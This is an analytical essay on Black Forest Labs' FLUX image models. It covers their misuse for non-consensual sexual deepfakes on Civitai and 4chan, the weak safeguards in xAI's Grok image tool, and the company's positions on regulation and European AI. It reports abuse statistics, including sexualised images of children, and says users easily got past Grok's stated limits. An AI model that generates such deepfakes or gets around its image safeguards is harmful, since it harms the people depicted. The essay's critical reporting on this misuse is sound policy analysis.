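By December 2024, less than five months after FLUX's release, people had downloaded its deepfake variants from Civitai about 722,000 times. The Stable Diffusion deepfake variants in the study had about 759,000 downloads, although Stable Diffusion dates from 2022. In December, 44% of new FLUX LoRAs on Civitai were for deepfakes. Making a deepfake LoRA took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

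In this study, a deepfake is any realistic depiction of a real person, sexual or not. Only 130 of the 1,271 FLUX models also met the researchers' criteria for sexual content. That is probably an undercount, since both sites banned sexual depictions of people who had not consented, which gave uploaders good reason to describe their models vaguely. Hawkins and colleagues also noticed that uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month FLUX.1 came out. The timing suggests that FLUX contributed, though there may have been other causes.

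In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Andreessen Horowitz backs both Civitai and Black Forest Labs. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an organised effort by users to respond to the ban by downloading the models from Civitai and uploading them elsewhere.

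More recent evidence comes from 4chan, an anonymous message board where people post photographs and ask others to turn them into sexual images. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from one of its boards, from late January to early March 2026, and identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes. More than half depicted people who were not celebrities. A detection service attributed 15.3% of the fully AI-generated images (roughly 2,000) to FLUX and 42.4% to the Stable Diffusion family. These attributions are estimates and may be wrong in individual cases, but the add-ons users shared on the board show a similar pattern. FLUX was the base for 29.5% of the 4,216 fine-tuned models they linked to, second only to SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion.

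Black Forest Labs hopes that its built-in safeguards, together with better moderation on Hugging Face and Civitai, will greatly reduce the spread of harmful add-ons. The 4chan findings cast doubt on how much moderation can help. Almost all the sexually explicit models came through a single archive site, and people could still download them there even though Hugging Face or Civitai had already deleted 63% of the site's models at least once. Rombach had conceded that withdrawal "can be difficult", which understates the problem.

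The findings leave more hope for the safeguards, because Cui and colleagues do not separate FLUX.1 from FLUX.2. Many of the add-ons may be for the older models, which the company released before the safety work that Cinder tested. Rombach's case would be stronger if abusers were still using FLUX.1 because FLUX.2 had proved too difficult to retrain, and much weaker if they had moved to FLUX.2. Counting the add-ons by version would be more useful for judging this than another comparison with Hunyuan.

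Video will probably matter more from now on. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that developers foreseeably contribute to avoidable harm when they train realistic video models without effectively filtering out sexual material, fail to add sufficient safeguards after training, and then publish the weights. Black Forest Labs can answer that it filters its data and trains its models to resist misuse. Wan, Alibaba's open video model, suggests this may not be enough. Its developers also reported filtering inappropriate content from the training data, yet users fine-tuned it to produce sexual material, and Cui and colleagues attribute 66.5% of the videos in their sample to Wan. FLUX 3 can make video, but so far Black Forest Labs appears to have published weights only for its image model. Publishing the video model too would increase the risk.

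### Grok

The company's best-known misuse case involved a hosted service. In August 2024, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an image generator based on FLUX.1 to its chatbot Grok, and users of the social network X were soon sharing the results. Quartz described pictures of Taylor Swift in lingerie, Barack Obama stabbing Joe Biden, and Bill Gates taking cocaine. Bloomberg's *This tiny startup is helping Musk's Grok with image generation* mentioned images of Mickey Mouse and Pikachu with guns. Grok told users that it avoided pornographic and excessively violent images, so either xAI had few working safeguards or people got around them easily.

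Black Forest Labs was involved, since the two companies had announced their partnership. Quartz printed no comment from Rombach or anyone else at his company. In his statement to the Internet Watch Foundation seven months later, he committed the company to preventing misuse but did not mention Grok.

The episode is weak evidence against open weights, because xAI ran the service, could see every request and could have refused the worst of them. Critics of open models want to keep that kind of control. The episode is stronger evidence against relying on deployers to moderate. Black Forest Labs now argues that ordinary moderation can remove most of the remaining risk, but one of its first prominent partners moderated very little.

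WIRED reported in April 2026 that Black Forest Labs had declined a new deal with xAI because the work would have been operationally too difficult. The company may also have had misgivings about safety, as Grok's reputation had become worse. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used Grok to make 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, though they do not connect those images with FLUX. But the reported reason is no evidence that Black Forest Labs would turn away a large customer over safety.

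## What he asks of governments and wants for Europe

Rombach does not want governments to leave safety entirely to the companies. He told the G7 leaders that they had a role too, "from safety tools to evaluation standards to targeted regulation", and he praised the United States, the European Union and Britain for developing new legal strategies against sexual deepfakes. In the text that Black Forest Labs published, he also warned against "a focus on suppression over diffusion". (Diffusion here means spreading the technology, not removing noise from pictures.)

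Rombach had only a few minutes and left out details such as who should set the evaluation standards and which regulation would count as targeted. Laws that punish people for making or sharing sexual deepfakes are easy for him to support, because they put the duty on the person who misuses the model and require little of its developer. Evaluation standards would require more of developers, including his own company. Black Forest Labs now chooses which rivals to compare itself with and does not publish how often its own models fail. A common standard could take both choices away from the company, so Rombach deserves credit for asking for one.

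### Disclosure or limits

Adam Chen, who heads the company's legal team, and Ben Brooks, who leads its public policy work, have gone into more detail. They did so in *Open Models, Measurable Safeguards*, a friendly interview by a16z, which is an investor in the company. The positions below are theirs, and Rombach may not share all of them.

Brooks said that restricting access to general-purpose technology "should be a measure of last resort". He was thinking of bills that would license developers, put export controls on weights or create new kinds of liability. He would like governments to first work out where existing law falls short. He accepts that there was a real gap in the United States, which had no federal criminal liability for non-consensual intimate imagery until 2025.

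He also thinks policymakers expect developers to fix too much inside the model, from political deepfakes to copyright, when many of these risks depend on how someone uses it. Chen gave the example of customers who make illustrated stories for children, who need very different limits on gore from those who design video games. The company therefore tries to remove what is clearly illegal and lets its customers decide about the rest.

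Brooks has little objection to laws that make developers disclose their risk assessments and test results. He objects to laws that "draw a line in the sand about acceptable risk", because a closed developer can meet such a limit more easily by counting the effect of the filters on its own servers. An open developer cannot assume that users will run filters.

He illustrated this with two Californian bills. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing the most expensive models if they posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and would have let the state sue over the harm. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, mainly requires the largest developers to publish how they manage such risks and to report serious incidents. Brooks called the move from SB 1047 to SB 53 "the right direction", without endorsing either bill. Both bills address catastrophic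 risks, such as the use of mass-casualty weapons, and apply to models that probably cost far more to train than FLUX did, so the company is mostly interested in the precedent.

Relying on disclosure is risky because it may come too late. If a company publishes a bad test result for a model on its own servers, customers can complain, a regulator can step in, and the company can repair the model or switch it off. But suppose a developer finds that its video model produces abusive material in one attempt out of five, publishes that number, and releases the weights the same afternoon. It has done everything a pure disclosure law requires, yet nobody can get the copies back. Brooks himself says withdrawal can be "very difficult".

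His complaint about unequal treatment is accurate, but the inequality partly reflects a difference in risk. He has a better case against a limit set without considering what is already available.

A narrower rule might meet most of his objections. Brooks said that some risks "don't require a lot of context", including sexual deepfakes and child abuse material. A government could most easily set fixed limits for these risks and test models against them before release. The company already uses Cinder's tests to help decide whether a model is ready. A law could require every developer to do the same and give an authority a few weeks to object. That would be targeted regulation in a fairly ordinary sense, and Rombach said nothing in Evian that rules it out.

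### The AI Act

In July 2025 Rombach signed an open letter asking the European Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Quinn, in *Tech Leaders Call to 'Stop the Clock' on EU AI Act*, counts 49 business leaders among the signatories, including Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* lists Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML among the signatories' employers. The signatories complained that the rules were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex, and wanted to give companies time to adapt and the EU time to simplify them.

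The letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of about 60 companies. According to the business news site BeBeez, the American investment firm General Catalyst brought the coalition together. General Catalyst also owns part of Black Forest Labs. The campaign was therefore less purely European than its name suggests, though that doesn't make the complaint wrong.

EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, and others replied within a week in an *Open letter* (2025). The 52 signatories opposed any delay and asked the Commission to enforce the Act, which they said contained hard-won legal protections for people. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission did not offer a general grace period at that stage. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses of AI.

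Black Forest Labs nevertheless signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which came out a week after Rombach's letter. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) states that signing will reduce companies' administrative burden and give them more legal certainty. Signing both the letter and the code is consistent, because a company can want a later deadline and still take the easiest route to meeting the current one.

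The code is also close to what Brooks says he wants. Its transparency chapter is largely a form for documenting the model, and a second chapter covers copyright. Only the safety and security chapter requires developers to manage serious risks, and it applies to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic" risks. FLUX is probably not one of those models. Elon Musk's xAI, by contrast, signed only the safety chapter.

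The European Commission (2026) also lists Black Forest Labs under both sections of a later code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, one for companies that provide generative systems and one for those that use them. As with its existing labels, the company can be sure of keeping its promises under the code only on its own servers.

Chen worries that rules of this kind favour large firms. He said people had expected the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to slow Big Tech's expansion in Europe, but it did the opposite because the big companies could afford so many lawyers, while his own team has four. This is a good reason to keep the paperwork short, but a weak one for exempting small developers from safety duties, because people have downloaded this small company's open models more than 50 million times from Hugging Face alone.

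### Optimism, speed and money

Rombach gave the AFP interview in a month when warnings about AI were unusually strong. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) describes a week in September when AI lab staff, American lawmakers and the EU all called for limits, while President Trump said he was not concerned about extinction. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to a second Chinese-language report on the interview.

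Rombach's remark that stupidity is the main thing that can wipe out humanity sounds like his answer to such fears. It is a weak answer, because many people who worry about AI worry that someone will do something stupid with it, and a more powerful system makes a stupid decision more harmful. His objection to control by a few companies is more substantial, but it is about who should hold the technology and doesn't address how fast anyone should develop it.

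Mensch was harsher that week. He told the broadcaster CNBC that the American safety debate had been a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down, Constantin (2026) reports in *'A cover for the negligence'*. Rombach made no such accusation in the published extracts. Asharq Al-Awsat adds to his call for optimism only the warning that Europe otherwise risks falling further behind.

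According to 葉's summary, Rombach said that when he founded Black Forest Labs, Europe had no real start-up scene for "frontier deep tech", meaning expensive research that may take years to pay off. He argued that developing a breakthrough model depends on speed, which depends on capital and computing power. This seems to contradict his remark in Helsinki that a lack of resources "forces innovation". Perhaps both are true at different stages. A few doctoral students with weak graphics chips can invent a method, but training a large video model with it takes many powerful chips.

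Zach Meyers, a digital policy specialist at the Brussels think tank CERRE, calls access to finance the "biggest obstacle" to AI growth and innovation in Europe. He told AFP that most European companies borrow from banks, which are usually more cautious about new technology than venture capital funds. Figures from the Centre for Future Generations support both men. Europe hosts 5–6% of the world's AI computing power, compared with roughly 75% in the United States, and attracts 6% of funding for AI start-ups.

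If Meyers is right, a change of mindset won't help unless it reaches the people who control the money. A European founder who can raise money only from American funds may build a very successful company without making Europe more independent.

Public money also goes to American suppliers. On 19 October 2026 the German government announced a partnership with Nvidia to bring more of its chips to Germany. A German science press office asked five researchers for their views, including Björn Ommer, who led the university group in which Rombach helped invent latent diffusion. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) considered the partnership sensible but no substitute for sovereignty in hardware and software. They thought Europe had its best chance of catching up in specific applications.

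In *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), Mensch warns that Europe will get "leftovers" if it stops building the most advanced models, because the owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen puts more emphasis on using AI well. Rombach's position has elements of both views, since he wants Europe to build models, and open weights would also help businesses that only want to use them.

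### How European the company is

Rombach often appears on stage as a champion of European AI. Before the London session on sovereign AI, he spoke in a debate called "Open Source is Europe's Best Bet in AI", which a 2025 conference programme listed under "Tech Sovereignty". But he told fDi Intelligence, in a remark quoted by GTAI, "We are not like an exotic, southern-German local AI company."

There is no contradiction if "strategic independence" means the independence of the people who use the models. In Evian, Rombach told American, Japanese and Canadian leaders as well as Europeans that "businesses around the world" depend on a handful of firms. A company does not have to be local to help reduce that dependence. Brooks instead describes open models to American audiences as a vehicle for "soft power" and warns that DeepSeek's models avoid subjects such as Taiwan because of Chinese censorship.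 A European could make a milder version of the same argument about relying on American models.

Black Forest Labs has a good claim to be European by location, since its headquarters are in Freiburg. Rombach called the decision to settle there "the best thing that we have done so far". He argues that Silicon Valley's competition for talent drives up salaries and distracts people from their work, while his team in the Black Forest is "super focused". The company recruits from universities across Europe. Rombach also said the University of Freiburg had produced two of the most influential works related to the company's technology. One was probably U-Net, a 2015 network design that Stable Diffusion used to remove noise.

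But he said that a company doesn't need to "only" be in a major tech hub, and Black Forest Labs does have a second base in San Francisco, which he called "the heart of innovation" when he announced the $300 million round, as quoted by BeBeez. The public licence for FLUX.1 [dev] names Black Forest Labs Inc., an American corporation, as the licensor, so the company would probably have to obey if Washington imposed export controls on its models. Brooks first contacted the team because a congresswoman had asked the White House for such controls to stop the release of Stable Diffusion.

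Ownership is the weakest part of its claim. American firms led all three known funding rounds, including Andreessen Horowitz in the round the company kept private. European funds, including Creandum, Earlybird and Northzone, joined that round. The size of each stake is not public, so the founders may still control the company. Its reported $140 million contract with Meta creates another kind of dependence, because a customer that large can influence what a small company works on without owning any of it.

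Control of the weights matters most for Rombach's argument, and it varies by model. A German broadcaster that has downloaded FLUX.2 [klein] 4B can keep using it regardless of who buys Black Forest Labs or what Washington decides about future exports. To use FLUX 3.1 Image, the broadcaster would depend on a contract or the API, much as it would with an American supplier.
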